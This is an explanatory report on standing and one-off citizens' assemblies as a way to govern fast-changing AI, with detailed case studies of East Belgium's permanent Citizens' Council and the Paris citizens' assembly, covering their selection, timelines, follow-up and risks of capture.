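# Standing and One-Off Citizens' Assemblies for Governing Fast-Changing AI

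## What standing and one-off citizens' bodies are

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population. The members hear evidence on a public question, discuss it over several days and write recommendations for the body that convened them, usually a government or a parliament. Choosing members of a public body by lot is called sortition and dates back to ancient Athens. Modern organisers also balance the group to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Irish assemblies have considered same-sex marriage and abortion, and a French one considered climate policy. Organisers may also call an assembly a citizens' jury, panel or council, depending on the country and the size of the group. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives a range from 15 people meeting for a day or two to about 100 people deliberating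 for about 20 days.

The practice has spread quickly since about 2010. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, keeps a database of such processes. DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that campaigns for permanent assemblies, charted 733 processes from that database, covering 1986 to October 2023, in its *Assembling an Assembly Guide*. *From Projects to Permanence* (MacDonald-Nelson, Terry and colleagues, 2026), written by DemocracyNext staff, puts the worldwide total above 1,000 but counts only around 25 as institutionalised, which typically means that a law or regulation protects their continuity. So most of the experience with assemblies comes from groups that met on one question and then disbanded.

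### How an assembly runs

An assembly starts with a commissioner, the public authority that wants an answer, pays for the process and promises to respond. *Before the Assembly*, the preparation section of DemocracyNext's guide, allows at least two months for securing that promise and designing the process. The commissioner then hires an operator, a separate organisation that runs the lottery and the meetings independently. Budgets range from $47,500 for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France.

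The lottery has two stages. The operator first sends invitations to people picked at random, often 10,000 to 30,000, and asks who is willing to serve. A second draw then picks the members from among the volunteers, with quotas for gender, age, location and some marker of social position such as education. The quotas matter because young people, rural residents and people with lower incomes accept invitations less often. DemocracyNext advises organisers to send extra letters to areas where few people reply. It warns against giving seats directly to members of a missing group, who might feel they were there only to speak for that group.

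An assembly's demographic balance is still rough. Kalaycı and Micha (2026) point out in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* that six traits with three possible values each divide a population into more than 700 groups, far more than any assembly has seats. Organisers therefore set quotas one trait at a time, so an assembly can have the right number of rural members and of nurses but no rural nurses.

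Before the first session, a content group of experts with differing views prepares an information kit of 50 to 200 pages and a list of speakers. Members read the kit, question the speakers, and can ask for others if they think a viewpoint is missing. They then work in small groups, where trained facilitators make sure everyone speaks, and compare results with the full assembly. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* describes an iterative drafting process in which the small groups write recommendations, the whole assembly reviews them, the commissioner may ask for clarification, and the members settle the final wording.

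Members then vote on each recommendation, and only those with at least 75 to 80% support go into the report. Few proposals fail at this stage. Kyi and colleagues cite research in which three quarters of proposed policies had the agreement of more than 90% of members. The voting figures alone are not enough to tell whether deliberation brings people that close together or members drop the divisive proposals before the vote.

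The members hand their report in person to the authority that commissioned it. The report is normally advice, which the authority can refuse. DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly* recommends that authorities publish a response accepting or rejecting each recommendation with reasons, then a progress report after three months and another every six months after that. Nobody can make an authority follow this guidance unless a law or formal rule creates a duty to follow up.

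### Why people want them for AI

The first reason is that many questions about AI are not technical. Engineers can measure how often a diagnostic system errs, but a hospital must still decide how many errors to accept in exchange for shorter waiting lists. In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) argue that apparently technical decisions involve value-laden dilemmas like this one, and that the people affected should deliberate on them.

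In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Xiyue (2026) gives assemblies a narrower role. Xiyue argues that they are suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted within those limits. They are not suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which needs speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. Officials must act at once in an emergency, so an assembly can help only by setting the limits of their powers in advance. The post reasons from what each job requires and reports no trial of an AI assembly, but the division is sensible and affects how fast an assembly needs to be.

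The second reason is conflict of interest. AI companies profit from the systems whose limits they set, and governments fear falling behind one another. The political theorist Hélène Landemore complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a few companies and a couple of governments are deciding on everyone's behalf. Members chosen by lottery owe nothing to the companies or the governments. The OECD's *Bringing public judgement to democracy* (2021), a draft guide for officials, argues that interest groups find it hard to capture such members because there are no elections, campaigns or fundraising through which to reach them.

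That argument applies only to the members. Someone still writes the question, funds the assembly and invites the experts. In DemocracyNext's own model, the project team that appoints the content group includes the commissioner's representatives. A company or ministry could shape the outcome by choosing what the members read, without interfering with the lottery.

One remedy is to remove the sponsor. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign, likewise wants global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. Verhulst and Chwalisz object that no global public authority can enforce what such a body recommends. Landemore answers that a global text could work like the Universal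 Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which has gained weight over decades. That is slow for a field changing as fast as AI. An assembly that is independent of the powers it advises is also less likely to have a promise from any of them to respond.

### Standing, one-off and hybrid bodies

A one-off body meets to consider one question and dissolves after it reports. A standing body continues between questions. Its members rotate, typically every six months or year, and it usually has a permanent staff, or secretariat, that recruits members, organises evidence and tracks what happens to recommendations. A hybrid is a standing body that convenes a new one-off assembly for each question. The best-known hybrid is in East Belgium, a small German-speaking region.

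A standing body that rotates its members can represent small groups that a one-off assembly has to leave out. Kalaycı and Micha give the example of a population in which one group makes up half, a second a quarter, and two small groups an eighth each. In an assembly of four, proportional representation gives two seats to the first group and one to the second, which leaves one seat for the two small groups. A one-off assembly can seat only one of them, while a standing body can give the seat to each in turn.

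The gain is harder to secure over many panels. Kalaycı and Micha measure how far a group is from its nearest representative, relative to how spread out the group is. One of their methods keeps each panel representative, as well as all panels so far combined, but its guaranteed bound on that relative distance becomes about four times looser with each added panel. A second method requires only the combined panels to be representative, and its bound stays constant however many panels are added. Organisers who want small minorities to be represented over time may have to accept that some individual panels will look unbalanced.

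The labels "standing" and "one-off" are crude, because a citizens' body has four roles that can each be permanent or temporary: convening it, setting its question, deliberating, and following up. That makes sixteen possible designs.

French law requires public deliberation before new legislation on bioethics, and in the Austrian state of Vorarlberg residents can demand a citizens' council by collecting enough signatures. Both are among the OECD's models for making deliberation a regular part of government. They create a lasting duty or right to convene a deliberation without needing a permanent group of members.

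Officials usually choose the topic for a citizens' body, as they did in most of the 289 processes the OECD reviewed in 2020. Keeping the same members does not by itself change this. Toronto's planning department kept the same residents on a review panel for two years at a time but still set the agenda. The OECD advises any authority running such a panel to line up at least the first year's issues before it begins.

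The same people can deliberate each time, or new people can be chosen. The Toronto panel met 12 to 16 times in two years and spent its first three or four meetings only on learning, which could help with every later question. Members of a new assembly have to start learning from the beginning, but they have also had less time to grow close to officials.

Follow-up is the easiest of the four to make permanent, because a secretariat or parliamentary committee could do it, or the law could require a minister to do it, without any assembly member staying in office. It is also the easiest to forget, because a one-off assembly has disbanded by the time the first progress report is due.

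### Seven dates in the life of an assembly

Any of these designs can be tracked through the same seven stages, and the dates of those stages allow a fair comparison between bodies that otherwise have little in common.

| Stage | What marks it | Usual time, where DemocracyNext gives one |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | An event, date, request or measurement causes someone to call for an assembly | |
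| 2. Question set | The commissioner fixes the task | At least two months, including the design |
| 3. Members recruited | The second draw produces the list of members | About two months |
| 4. Deliberation | The members meet, from first session to last | At least four full days; 15 to 25 days for many national assemblies |
| 5. Report | The members hand over their recommendations | |
| 6. Official answer | The authority accepts or rejects each recommendation | First progress report three months after the assembly |
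| 7. Decision in force | A law, rule or budget takes effect | |

Cycle time is the time from the first stage to the sixth, the official decision on the recommendations. According to DemocracyNext, the members of a new assembly first meet after about four months, and their sessions are often spread over several more. Small processes can go faster. According to the OECD, a 27-member council on land use rights in Vorarlberg took ten weeks for preparation and the lottery, then met for two days within four weeks. A standing body should save time in the second and third stages because its staff and rules are already in place. A hybrid saves less because it runs a new lottery for each question.

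For most subjects a year between trigger and answer does little harm, but AI can change while an assembly is discussing it. DemocracyNext's *The Governance of a Citizens' Assembly* (2023) has organisers list the speakers about two months before an assembly and settle the information kit one to two months before. Suppose a parliament asks which tasks a company may give to an AI system without a person checking the work, and the kit describes systems that need checking every hour. If there is then a capability jump, a large rise within a few months in what AI systems can do, the minister who answers the report may be dealing with systems that work unattended for days, and the recommendations will concern products that are no longer sold. In the 2025 report of a Swiss assembly on AI, published by EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, participants remarked that the technology was developing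 "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". Landemore, who has long argued for in-person assemblies, now wants to begin with a mass online consultation because she thinks nothing else is fast enough.

Four tests follow from this. The first is memory, or whether a body keeps what it learned from one question to the next in its members, staff, documents or legal duties. The second is speed, which covers how long each cycle takes and whether the answer still fits the technology when it arrives. The third is capture, meaning control or systematic influence by an interested party, which for AI may be a company, a ministry or the body's own secretariat. The fourth is the trigger, meaning what causes an assembly to meet and whether the people it might embarrass can prevent it from meeting. A design can pass one test and fail another. For example, a permanent staff helps a body keep what it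 has learned, but also gives a lobbyist the same few people to influence year after year.

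## East Belgium's permanent Citizens' Council

German-speaking East Belgium has about 77,000 people in nine municipalities. Its 25-member parliament and its government make law on subjects such as health and education, and most of its politicians also have another job. Since 2019 it has also had a permanent Citizens' Council. The council's 24 residents choose questions for one-off citizens' assemblies and then check what politicians do with the answers, but they write no policy recommendations themselves. *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised* (El Herfi, Kies and Paulis, 2025), a study for Luxembourg's parliament, compared eight European schemes and rated this one the most legally and politically integrated.

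Politicians started East Belgium's permanent Citizens' Council. In 2017 the parliament asked 20 randomly chosen residents for advice on early-childhood policy, and the trial went well enough for members to want something more lasting. Later that year the head of the government, Oliver Paasch, met David Van Reybrouck, whose book *Against Elections* argues for giving people chosen by lot a regular place in politics. Van Reybrouck had helped to start the G1000, a 2011 Belgian experiment in deliberation, and the parliament invited the G1000's organisers to recruit experts and propose a model. Fourteen experts worked on the model for three days in July 2018. Niessen and Reuchamps (2022), who both sat in the expert group, recount this history in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament*. They call it a paradox that no citizens helped to design a model of citizen participation.

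The six parties disagreed about how far to go. The Christian Democrats, then the largest opposition party, preferred assemblies called case by case. Vivant, an anti-system party, wanted politicians to have a stronger duty to act on the results. All six still voted for the decree (a regional law) on 25 February 2019, three months before an election. Niessen and Reuchamps think the date helped, because opposing more citizen participation so close to a vote would have been politically risky.

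### How the decree works

Each year, after parliament has debated the government's programme, the council meets to choose subjects for the next twelve months. Under the original decree, it could take up proposals from two of its own members, a party group, the government or 100 residents who signed a joint request. Each party group and the government could submit up to three a year. The subject has to lie within the region's powers, although the Bureau, where all the party groups settle parliament's agenda, can approve an exception. In Bürgerdialog in Ostbelgien's *Themenaufruf*, the rules for suggesting a topic, the organisers ask residents for a problem with several possible solutions and discourage yes-or-no questions. How schools should teach with chatbots would therefore qualify as a topic, but whether to license AI companies would not.

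The council then writes the exact question, which requires at least 16 of its 24 members to be present. It also decides the assembly's size, dates, programme and budget, and appoints the facilitator, the experts and an advisory group that prepares the information. The whole scheme had a budget of 90,000 euros in 2019.

The scheme draws council members by lot from former assembly members, and under the 2019 decree they serve for 18 months. A third of the 24 seats change hands every six months, so 16 experienced members stay on when eight new ones join. Members elect a president, alternating between a man and a woman, to prepare and chair the meetings for six months. They aim for consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority. In 2019 they received 64 euros per meeting, or twice that if it lasted more than four hours.

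The first council had a different make-up because there were no former assembly members to draw from yet. The six party groups each appointed one resident. Six more members came by lot from the 2017 panel, and the last 12 came from a new lottery in which 115 of 1,000 invited people accepted. The council first met on 16 September 2019. The decree required the party appointees to leave first, once an assembly had produced people to replace them.

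For each question, the scheme recruits a new assembly of 25 to 50 people, balanced by age, gender, place and social background. Residents aged 16 or over can serve, including foreigners on the municipal registers, but most holders of political or judicial office cannot. The council can also exclude anyone with an unusually large personal interest in the subject, though they may appeal to the Bureau. Assemblies now seem to be near the bottom of that size range. BRF, the region's German-language broadcaster, reported in *Achte Bürgerversammlung startet* (2026) that the eighth assembly, on land use, would begin that September with about 30 members and five sessions. Members decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a four-fifths majority, and opponents can attach their reasons to the report.

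The third element is the permanent secretary, an employee of the parliament who handles the lottery, the logistics, the budget and the reports on follow-up. The council supervises her work and can give her instructions. But parliament's top official appoints her, and the Bureau must approve the yearly budget. Anna Stuers took the post in 2019 and still held it in March 2026. The council's membership turned over completely in that time, so she provides most of the continuity in the scheme's staff.

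The assembly's recommendations go to the Bureau, which passes them to the parliamentary committee responsible for the subject. At a public session, a delegation from the assembly presents them to the committee's members and the ministers concerned. The committee and the ministers then write an opinion on each recommendation, stating whether and how the authorities will carry it out and giving separate reasons for any refusal. The committee discusses the opinion with the assembly's members at a second public session and must hold a third session on progress within a year of the second. The council monitors the work in between through regular reports from the secretary, and the committee can agree to further sessions if it needs them.

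An assembly can only advise politicians, because Belgium's constitution reserves law-making to parliaments and governments, as Junius (2025) explains in *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics*. But the decree requires politicians to answer each recommendation in public, in front of the people who wrote it, and to come back a year later. When the committees presented their opinions on the seventh assembly's recommendations on 4 March 2026, 11 of the 25 members and a minister attended, according to the minutes in the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss IV*.

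### How the council and its staff share the work

Formally, the council organises the assemblies and the secretary assists. Junius interviewed 17 people in spring 2023, including four council members and ten assembly members, and found that the staff decided much more than the designers had intended. The secretariat draws up a list of experts for each assembly. The council has the final say but had always adopted that list. Council members said they meet once a month for a small fee and do not have time to do most of the work themselves. One admitted that the council could find it very hard to notice if the secretary manipulated the choice of experts. An official in the parliament's administration said it sometimes felt uncomfortable to hold so much subtle power.

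Junius's interviews identify an opening for a lobbyist, but he studied how vulnerable people thought the scheme was and did not try to establish whether anyone had captured it. He also found defences that worked. When assembly members and academic observers complained that a facilitator was steering the discussion, the secretariat called a meeting and the scheme replaced him. The secretariat answers to both the council and parliament, which the official found reassuring. No one had used the power to exclude assembly members with a conflict of interest. Press attention was a weaker safeguard, because journalists had covered the launch widely but hardly reported on the assemblies' recommendations.

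Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues attended the meetings of the first two assemblies, on care and on inclusive education, and saw a similar dependence on staff (*Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, 2024). The Covid pandemic interrupted both assemblies. When members came back, the moderator summed up their progress and set the agenda, drawing on what the experts had said and largely leaving out points that members had raised. Nearly all the experts on the secretary's shortlists came from East Belgium, and members did not ask for others. That is a problem in a region of 77,000 people, where a local expert on care may well work for a body that the recommendations would affect. The official later told Junius that the scheme relied mostly on experts from Germany with no stake in the region, so practice seems to have improved.

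The council's follow-up work has grown beyond what the decree requires. The decree provides for written progress reports to the council but does not specify what members should do with them. Members had to invent a method, including a recommendation tracker that the secretary suggested. In an early attempt at follow-up, some members met an elected official to discuss combining nursing training with paid work, found the official unprepared and unwilling to engage, and resigned from the council. At the final hearing, politicians accused these members of giving up, and one of the members accused the politicians of "sheer unwillingness".

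After that quarrel, politicians began inviting the council to committee meetings more often. In *The Ostbelgien Model*, a review of the first five years, Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) report that the council now regularly sets up informal meetings with ministers and committee chairs, and that its representatives attend committee sessions to explain what an assembly meant. This closer contact depends on a few committed people. Junius found that the members who presented their assembly's recommendations in parliament were mostly older, highly educated men, so the group politicians heard from was less balanced than the assembly chosen by lottery.

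### What parliament changed after five years

Parliament amended the decree five years after passing it, with the support of every party group. One change removed the 100-signature threshold for topics proposed by residents. Velghe and colleagues explain that residents rarely reached it. Any resident's proposal can now go before the council, which weighs it against the others.

A second change cut the number of assemblies. The 2019 decree required at least one a year and allowed three. The amended decree provides for five in each five-year legislative term, or about one a year. Staff and council members could not keep up with more, because each assembly needs a year or more of follow-up. The pandemic delayed the care assembly's follow-up until it overlapped with that of the inclusive-education assembly. Gebauer and colleagues report that council members felt overwhelmed and decided to hold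 only one assembly a year, and the amendment made that decision law. It also leaves little room for urgent questions, for which the 2019 decree already had no special procedure.

The most sensitive change concerns the agenda, and accounts of it differ. Pesch, who covered the session for BRF, reported that the Bureau would in future be able to propose topics and that the council would be allowed to choose from three proposals. Velghe and colleagues write that at least one of the topics picked "should be" one proposed by the Bureau. Pesch thus describes a right to make suggestions, while Velghe and colleagues describe an obligation on the council to accept one. The two accounts are compatible if the Bureau submits three topics and the council must take one of them for at least one assembly per legislative term. But neither account quotes the amended article or makes clear whether the council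 could turn down all three.

The difference matters because the 2019 decree already let the government and the party groups propose topics, but the council was free to ignore them. A reserved place would be a new kind of power, covering a fifth of the agenda with five assemblies in a legislative term. Velghe and colleagues report that parliament wanted more contact with citizens and their advice on matters that would soon be a political priority. They think this could give citizens more influence over policy at an early stage, but advise watching how much control parliament takes over the agenda.

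Parliament also changed how long council members serve. According to Pesch, it aligned their terms with the assemblies, and Velghe and colleagues report that a third of the council leaves after each assembly. If both are right and assemblies take place about once a year, a full term would last around three years instead of 18 months. Members would have longer to learn the job, but fewer former assembly members would get to serve.

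### One question from start to finish

The sixth assembly considered how East Belgium's schools can teach emotional skills so that pupils are ready for the future. The dates below come from BRF and from the file's chronology in *Ausschuss II* of the Parliament of the German-speaking Community.

| Date | Step | Months since the choice of topic |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | The council chooses the topic | 0 |
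| 19 November 2024 | The assembly's recommendations reach parliament | 8 |
| 5 February 2026 | The committee holds its third public session, on progress | 23 |
| 19 March 2026 | The committee votes on its final report | 24 |
| 30 March 2026 | The full parliament adopts the report and closes the file | 24 |

Two years passed between the choice of topic and the last vote, and the rules account for much of that time. The decree bars assemblies in the six months before a regional election, so the assembly could not have met in the spring before East Belgium's June 2024 election. The decree also allows a year between the second and third public sessions, which members call the implementation year, so that politicians have time to act.

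The cycle time is shorter because it ends with the official answer, which in East Belgium is the opinion that the committee discusses with the assembly at the second session. If the parliament kept to its one-year limit, the second session on the sixth assembly took place no earlier than 5 February 2025. That would make the cycle time at least ten or eleven months from the choice of topic, including more than two months for parliament's reply. The reply to the first assembly took about as long. According to *The Ostbelgien Model*, a short guide with the same title as the five-year review, the care assembly presented its recommendations in early October 2020 and had a 30-page official opinion by mid-December. So even a parliament with a legal duty to reply to a few dozen citizens needed around ten weeks to write a reasoned answer.

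The next cycle has already started. On 17 November 2026 BRF reported in *Bürgerrat Ostbelgien sucht neue Themen für Bürgerversammlung 2027* that the council was asking residents for topics. They have until 18 December to propose one and can also vote on the proposals. The council publishes the proposals it finds admissible and will choose one in the new year, taking the votes into account. The assembly will meet in autumn 2027. If parliament then takes as long as it did with the sixth assembly, it will close the file in spring 2029, more than two years after the call. That may be acceptable for land use, but it would be far too slow for a question about a particular AI system.

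Even with a permanent secretary, rules and meeting rooms in place, nearly a year passes between the call for topics and the first session. The annual cycle causes most of the wait, since the council runs one assembly at a time while following up on earlier ones. In autumn 2026 it was collecting topics for 2027 just after the land-use assembly had begun, and the seventh assembly's recommendations were still in their implementation year.

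### What became of the recommendations

*Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an article for the scheme's fifth anniversary, reports that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in whole or in modified form, and either carried them out or reflected them in its decisions. Supporters cite this figure more than any other. Seven of the 41 came from the assembly on care, 20 from the one on affordable housing, and the remaining 14 from those on inclusive education and digital inclusion.

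Some of the changes are substantial. Nursing students can now get a scholarship, which they must repay if they later work outside the region. Every residential care centre has a council of relatives. After the inclusive-education assembly, parliament passed a law in 2022 to create an advisory board for people with disabilities, and the government appointed its members in April 2023. A region this small can put such changes into effect quickly.

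The number 41 is harder to interpret because the article gives no total from which to calculate a success rate. The care and inclusive-education assemblies alone made 45 recommendations, and the article does not say how many came from the other two. The 41 also combines recommendations that politicians adopted unchanged with ones they rewrote. Gebauer and colleagues separated these cases for the first two assemblies by going through parliament's final reports.

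| Response from parliament and government | Care | Inclusive education |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2 | 6 |
| Support with minor changes | 3 | 4 |
| Support with major changes | 4 | 7 |
| Already exists | 4 | 5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 9 |
| Total classified | 13 | 31 |

Politicians fully supported eight of these 44 recommendations. They made major changes to 11, and Gebauer and colleagues found that some changes ran against what the citizens had wanted. For example, the care assembly proposed several formats of nursing training with easy transfers between them, to compete with neighbouring Germany. The government replied that it could not act without Belgium's other language communities and feared that the quality of training would fall. Instead, it offered easier entry for people who already had a lower qualification in care. A tally of adopted recommendations can include cases like this one,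 even though the citizens did not get what they proposed.

Another nine recommendations asked for things that already existed. Gebauer and colleagues connect this to how the assemblies began, with members hearing from experts on the first day without a briefing on the region's powers or current policies. Six of these recommendations were still useful, because politicians accepted that they had not made the existing service visible or accessible enough. The nine recommendations that politicians refused all came from the assembly on inclusive education, where members had been reluctant to delete ideas from colleagues who had dropped out during the pandemic. Politicians mostly answered that a broader recommendation already covered the point or that the proposal was symbolic, such as a themed day on inclusion.

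Velghe and colleagues report that, in response, organisers now encourage members to explain the reasons behind each recommendation, so that lawmakers can act on the idea when they cannot use the wording. This modest change in method has passed from one set of citizens to the next, which a standing staff is supposed to make possible. The change also gives politicians more freedom to decide what the citizens meant.

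The count also does not show that the assemblies caused the changes. The birthday article lists new staffing standards in care and an average pay rise of about 12% among the care assembly's effects. Gebauer and colleagues found that the recommendation on carers' working conditions matched reforms the government had already begun, and they say the same about teacher training in the inclusive-education assembly. An assembly may have sped up such reforms or strengthened a minister's position in budget talks. The official reports are not enough to settle this, because politicians wrote them to account for their own decisions.

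The duty to give reasons has clearer support. Stuers, who runs the scheme and so has an interest in its success, said participants felt taken seriously because the committees gave detailed, understandable reasons for the recommendations they did not carry out. Observations by Gebauer and colleagues also support the duty. Politicians refused nearly a third of the inclusive-education recommendations without causing major discontent, whereas the earlier care assembly had led to resignations even though they refused none of its recommendations. By the time of the inclusive-education assembly, politicians were talking to the council regularly, so written reasons may matter less than discussing them with the council.

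Politicians have also tried to lower expectations. BRF reported that in a debate on the fifth assembly, about integrating immigrants, José Grommes of the governing party ProDG called the dialogue a serious democratic process, not a wish list. Mechtilde Neuens, a member of parliament who had earlier taken part in the dialogue as a citizen, added that the implementation year was too short for some recommendations and that the government should keep reporting afterwards. Without further reports, proposals that need longer could lapse once parliament ends its follow-up.

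Of the first six assemblies, the fourth, on digital inclusion, came closest to AI. On 25 March 2024 the government presented its digital strategy to the assembly's members. The strategy refers to the Citizens' Dialogue several times and adopts several of the recommendations, including information events for parents outside school, services that older people can use, and ways to deal with public offices both online and offline. Parliament discussed the assembly's recommendations in the same session in which it amended the decree. The assembly was well timed, because ministers could include its proposals in a plan covering the whole subject. The plan would probably have included some of them anyway, since helping parents and older people is a common aim of digital policy. The proposals also concern access to technology, so they are weak evidence of how a similar group would handle limits on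 what AI systems may do.

Niessen and Reuchamps helped to design the model and also co-wrote the study with Gebauer and the five-year review with Velghe. Their team at UCLouvain is responsible for observing the scheme. They disclosed their role in the design, and their findings are often unflattering, including the low share of recommendations with full support and the weak briefing of members. Their closeness to the project gave them access to meetings that outsiders rarely see, but it could also affect which comparisons they make. Their praise for the model's legal anchoring deserves more weight because El Herfi and colleagues, who worked outside the team, agree. Junius, also from outside the team, provides the main check on how the assemblies are run.

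### School smartphones: from a partial ban to a total one

The best available test of whether one assembly learns from another is the ban on smartphones in schools. *The Ostbelgien Model*, a case study by the British foundation Carnegie UK, reports that a citizens' assembly proposed a partial ban in 2022 and that a later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025. The case study doesn't name either group, but judging by their subjects, the most likely candidates are the assemblies on digital inclusion and on pupils' emotional skills.

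If the case study is right, a different group of citizens reconsidered a question within about three years and reached a stricter answer, and the authorities followed it. A one-off assembly could not have done this, because nobody would have had the job of convening another group. East Belgium's assemblies meet every year, and the council that sets their questions includes people who sat in earlier ones. Someone on the council or the staff could have told the later group what the first had proposed and how it had worked in schools.

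It is less certain whether anyone did so. The 2019 decree does not require a new assembly to read earlier recommendations or to receive a report on their effects. The later group might have started from the evidence on the partial ban, or its members might have arrived with the views that parents and teachers already held. In the second case, citizens would have had another chance to speak, but the scheme would not have passed on any knowledge to them. The papers given to the later group would help to settle this. If they included the 2022 proposal and an account of what schools had done with it, the ban would be an example of institutional memory.

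## Paris and Brussels: a permanent assembly and committees called by petition

In East Belgium, one group of residents chooses the question and a different group answers it. Paris gives both jobs to the same 100 people and replaces all of them after about a year. The Brussels regional parliament has standing rules that let residents who collect 1,000 signatures request a temporary committee of members of parliament and people drawn by lot.

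### How the Paris assembly works

The Paris assembly grew out of a 2019 consultation on local democracy that drew more than 9,000 contributions. The city council, the Conseil de Paris, founded it in October 2021 as a permanent institution with a changing membership. The dates come from *Paris*, a history by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy. The group says it wrote the article with the help of AI, but the city's documents support most of it.

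The first cohort of the Paris assembly sat from November 2021 to March 2023, the second from July 2023 to July 2024, and the third from September 2024 for roughly a year. For the first, the city invited 10,000 people from an electoral roll of about 1.35 million and chose the 100 members from those who showed interest. Since the second cohort, 80 members have come from the electoral roll. Another 15 seats go to residents from outside the European Union and five to people aged 16 or 17, none of whom can vote in city elections. The city also balances the group by gender, age, education and district. Ville de Paris (2024) told applicants for the third cohort that a bailiff supervises the final draw.

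Members of the Paris assembly can put questions to councillors and submit two kinds of text. A *vœu* is a formal wish that asks the city to do something but changes no rule by itself. A *délibération* is the form in which the council takes its ordinary decisions, so a citizens' version is in effect a bill. Under rules that the council amended in October 2023, the assembly can submit one such bill a year. The bill must go through the deputy mayor in charge of citizen participation, and the council can vote it down. The third cohort's bill, *De nouveaux pouvoirs pour décider des Parisiennes et Parisiens* (Assemblée citoyenne de Paris, 2025), cites this rule. The right still goes further than anything in East Belgium, where citizens make recommendations and politicians decide what legal text, if any, to draft from them.

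The members control only part of their agenda. The second cohort chose to work on "garden streets", where plants and open soil replace much of the tarmac. Its other subject, homelessness, came from the city executive. Homelessness became that year's citizens' bill, while the members' own subject went to the council as a wish. The third cohort opened on 19 September 2024 and picked its question from four proposals eight days later, which left members little time to come up with another.

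### The 2024 bill on homelessness

The homelessness group worked for eight months, held about 30 hearings and made site visits. Members then worked with city officials and the executive to put their recommendations into legal form, and the full assembly approved the text before it went to the council's committees. The group's spokespeople presented it at the council's session of 8–12 July 2024 (Conseil de Paris, *Vœu relatif aux rues-jardins*, 2024), and councillors adopted it. The city calls it the first municipal bill in France that a citizens' assembly developed directly, although Mehr Demokratie also credits the first Paris cohort with one draft resolution.

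| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | The second cohort holds its opening session |
| June 2024 | The cohort finishes its work |
| 8–12 July 2024 | The council debates and adopts the bill |
| September 2024 | Every district has a committee that plans help for individual homeless people |
| April 2025 | The city gives a first public account of progress and invites members to speak |
| July 2025 | The city publishes a progress report on all 20 measures |

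Paris gave its official answer within weeks of the assembly finishing its work, while East Belgium's parliament needs about ten weeks to write a reasoned reply. Paris is faster because officials and members agree on the wording first, so the council has a finished text to vote on. This makes the process less transparent. In East Belgium anyone can look up which recommendations the politicians refused and why, but the text published in Paris leaves out anything officials talked the members out of. The council adopted everything the first cohort submitted, which may owe more to the joint drafting than to the councillors' enthusiasm.

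The progress report *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (Ville de Paris, 2025) marks each of the 20 measures as done, under way or not done. Some replies match the request much more closely than others.

| What the bill asked for | What the city reported in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Plan at least 3,000 new shelter places | Several sites open; two more due by September, for about 130 people |
| A committee in every district to follow individual cases | In place since September 2024, with plans for more than 200 people that year |
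| Social workers who go to homeless people | A mobile team of six, still recruiting, at work since spring 2025 |
| A study following young people from care between the ages of 17 and 25 | A short study of people who had recently left care, due in autumn 2025 |
| A large campaign to persuade landlords to join a social letting scheme | A relaunch plan and a survey of 422 landlords |
| Consider a new kind of financial aid | A grant of up to 500 euros for essentials, within an existing fund for young people |

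The district committees are the clearest success. They started two months after the vote, cover the whole city and have handled identifiable cases. Two months is quick for a new body in 20 districts, so officials had probably begun preparing while the members were still drafting. The shelter places are the clearest shortfall. The city lists buildings it has opened but gives no total to compare with the 3,000.

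Some entries describe things that were happening anyway. Since April 2024, homeless people have been able to go to any of the city's three social reception offices instead of the one for their category. Early that year the city also decided to make permanent a service that checks which benefits people are missing. Both decisions came before the council's vote. The public housing target is also part of a wider city policy. The only account in Paris comes from the city department that also runs the assembly, whereas in East Belgium researchers checked such overlaps against parliament's files.

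Unlike the bill, the request for garden streets was a wish, which is not binding. The members asked for 100 garden streets by the end of the council's term in 2026, each with at least half its surface as open, permeable ground. A year later the city named seven places that it thought now qualified, and called the 50% figure a goal, since pipes, bus lanes and fire-engine access get in the way. But the council wrote garden streets into its biodiversity plan in March 2025. The same month, 66% of those who voted in a city referendum supported making 500 more streets green and car-free. The wish had entered policy about as firmly as the bill had, which suggests that the executive's support matters more than a text's legal form.

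### What the city remembers between cohorts

Paris has no group like East Belgium's council, where experienced members overlap with new ones. All 100 members of a cohort leave together. A city department and its files remain, along with a promise the city calls the *droit de suite*, a right to know what became of the proposals. The department keeps that promise after a cohort has left. In July 2025 it issued a second edition of the first cohort's *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (2025), more than two years after that group had finished.

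For three years after their term, former members can also attend a forum that meets before each council session, where residents from several participatory bodies discuss the agenda with representatives of the executive. Someone who worked on the homelessness bill can therefore come back in 2026 and ask about the 3,000 places. This follow-up depends on former members choosing to attend while they still have the right to.

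The third cohort spent its year on how to make democracy in Paris continuous, and 48 of its 100 members took part in the workshops. The resulting bill also has 20 measures. One would give members of all the city's participatory bodies the right to follow up on their proposals, and another proposes citizens' assemblies in the districts. Mehr Demokratie reports that the council adopted the bill in 2025. By October of that year, a working group of assembly members, local politicians and officials had drawn up a framework for the district assemblies (Ville de Paris, 2025).

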